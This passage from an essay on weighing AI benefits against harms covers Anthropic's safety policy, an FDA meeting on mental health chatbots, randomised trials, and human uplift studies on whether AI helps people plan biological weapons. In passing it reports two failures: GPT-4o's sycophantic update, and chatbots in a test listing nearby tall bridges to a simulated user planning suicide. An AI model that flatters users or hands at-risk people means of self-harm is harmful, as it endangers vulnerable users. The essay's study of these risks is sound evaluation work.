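A developer that overstates the benefit by a factor of three will accept three times the probability of catastrophe.

Anthropic's policy no longer commits the company to keeping risk acceptably low regardless of what its rivals do. The company reasons that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the world could end up less safe. This may be right, but a developer that discounts the harm its rivals would cause anyway should treat benefits the same way. If rivals would soon offer a model that does 90% as much good, a new model adds only the remaining 10%.

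Evidence of benefit varies in strength. OpenAI launched its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025 partly because of signs that users liked it. Google has stronger evidence for one use of its Gemini models. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes a randomised trial of a tutoring feature that measured the progress of 1,763 students at 12 schools in mathematics over eight weeks. A trial like this can estimate *B* for one feature and one group of users. A decision to release a general-purpose model would have to combine many such estimates, and most uses have none.

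Developers also have to choose an outcome that matters. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that an AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. The measured benefit would therefore depend on whether developers counted better decisions or healthier patients.

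### The counterfactual for harm

Claims of harm need the same test. At the FDA meeting, the computer scientist William Agnew said that chatbots giving therapeutic advice were "hurting and killing people" and cited cases in which users had killed themselves or left their partners. Agnew's co-presenter, the psychologist Desmond Ong, acknowledged that nobody knows how often harmful conversations occur.

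Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and 1,400 of them (14 in every 100,000) would die by suicide each year without it. If the chatbot raised the rate by 5%, there would be 1,470 deaths, and if it lowered the rate by 5%, there would be 1,330. In both cases, reporters could find many people who had confided in the chatbot shortly before they died. They could find the people who would have died without it only through testimonials, which are biased toward showing a benefit.

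Raw counts of distressed users are no better, because distressed people are more likely to seek out a mental health chatbot. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 users in the earlier example have a serious crisis, and that 3 of them would have had one anyway, so the chatbot causes 2. A different safeguard would halve the harm that the chatbot causes but turn away 20% of users. It would prevent one crisis and lose 24 improvements, which is too many for someone willing to give up 10 improvements to prevent a crisis. But a regulator with the same threshold who attributed all 5 crises to the chatbot would expect the safeguard to prevent 2.5, losing 9.6 improvements for each, and would wrongly impose it.

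Case reports can still justify action. If a transcript shows a chatbot encouraging someone to hurt themselves, the company should fix that fault, whatever the chatbot's average effect. An average can also hide harm. If a chatbot prevents 70 deaths and causes 70 others, the total number of deaths doesn't change, but a safeguard that prevented the deaths it causes, without reducing the number it prevents, would save 70 lives.

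Demanding a trial for every claim of harm is also impractical, because serious harm is much rarer than benefit and takes a much larger trial to detect. A trial with about 240 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit in the example, where 40% improve instead of 28%. If 4 in 1,000 people come to harm with the chatbot and 2 in 1,000 would without it, a trial needs almost 12,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. A regulator that accepted only statistically significant trial results would therefore recognise most real benefits but miss most serious harms.

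Researchers can test a chatbot's behaviour directly. Ong's team gave chatbots messages that a therapist might hear from clients and found that they responded especially badly to delusions and suicidal thoughts. When a simulated user seemed to be planning suicide, some chatbots listed tall bridges nearby. The test shows that these chatbots failed to recognise the danger, but not how many deaths this would cause, since a web search would also find the bridges.

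The absence of reported harm needs the same scrutiny. Hull said that the FDA had relaxed its rules for low-risk mental health tools during the COVID-19 pandemic without any major adverse events. That is reassuring only if someone would have noticed and reported such events. Dorsey asked who would notice and report them for chatbots that people use without a doctor.

### Trials of dangerous assistance

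Researchers who study whether AI could help people make weapons consider the counterfactual more carefully than most people who claim that AI benefits its users. A "human uplift study" measures how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task compared with existing tools such as web search, often in a randomised trial. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, note that Anthropic ran its own controlled trial of whether AI helps people plan and acquire biological weapons. They add that such a trial is much less informative to outsiders who can't examine its methods.

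The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory was of this kind. Its task, a routine piece of genetic engineering with harmless materials, stood in for something dangerous. On the first attempt, three of the five beginners with ChatGPT completed it, compared with one of the five with only the internet. None of them had done anything like it before, so without a control group all three successes might have seemed due to ChatGPT. The control group's result suggests that one of them would have happened anyway. With so few people, this is very uncertain, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if ChatGPT made no difference.

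Subtracting what people could do without an AI assistant lowers the estimates of both its harm and its benefit. A company therefore has a commercial reason to use a control group when it measures harm but not when it measures benefit. This incentive doesn't make uplift studies wrong, since the subtraction is correct in both cases. But a company that subtracts what web search provides from its estimate of harm should do the same for its estimate of benefit.

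### The cost of waiting for trials

Demanding a trial before release also has a downside. If the chatbot in the example would have 100,000 users in its first year, a year's delay means 12,000 fewer improvements and 200 fewer serious harms. Even if each harm counts as 10 improvements, the delay does much more harm than good. But officials who are waiting for a trial don't yet know that the chatbot works.

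Suppose officials think the chatbot's net benefit is equally likely to be 120 improvements per 1,000 users each year or zero. Either way, it seriously harms 2 users, which cancels out 20 improvements. Releasing it untested is worth 40 improvements a year on average, which is the average benefit of 60 minus 20 for the harm. If a one-year trial would show whether the chatbot works, officials could remove it if it didn't, which would raise the average in later years to 50.

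| Policy | Value in the trial year, per 1,000 users | Value in each later year | How long the product must last for the trial to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a trial | 40 | 40 | No trial |
| Trial before release | 0 | 50 | More than 5 years |
| Access for a random half during the trial | 20 | 50 | More than 3 years |
| Access for everyone except a few hundred controls | About 40 | 50 | More than 1 year |

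Few AI products will stay the same for five years, which is a good argument against requiring trials before release. Trials are still possible, because measuring the benefit takes only a few hundred people and everyone else can use the product in the meantime.

The result depends on the harm being modest and the release being reversible. If each harm counted as 50 improvements instead of 10, releasing the chatbot untested would be worth −40 a year, and a trial should come first. A trial should also come first if the company couldn't withdraw the product later. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies often can't withdraw open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

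At the FDA meeting, the cardiologist Thomas Maddox worried that the committee was asking for so much evidence that no product would ever win approval. Maddox suggested that companies could collect some of it after approval, for example from 10% of cases each year. Germany can similarly list an app provisionally for a year while the company gathers evidence. Collecting evidence later reduces the delay, but the data have the same flaw as any before-after study unless some people go without the product.

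Decision-makers can also underestimate benefits, for example if they rely on a trial as small as the London trial of Wysa. If they treat an inconclusive result as proof of no benefit, they will assume that no safeguard can reduce benefits. In the example, they might accept a safeguard that turned away 40% of users to prevent a single serious harm, even though it would also prevent 48 improvements.

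Some chatbots do help people. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports improvements in anxiety, depression, well-being and life satisfaction in the trial with 995 distressed students. This is a reason to judge each product on its own evidence. Good results for another chatbot don't show that Ash works, and weak evidence for Ash doesn't justify restricting a chatbot that has done well in a controlled trial.
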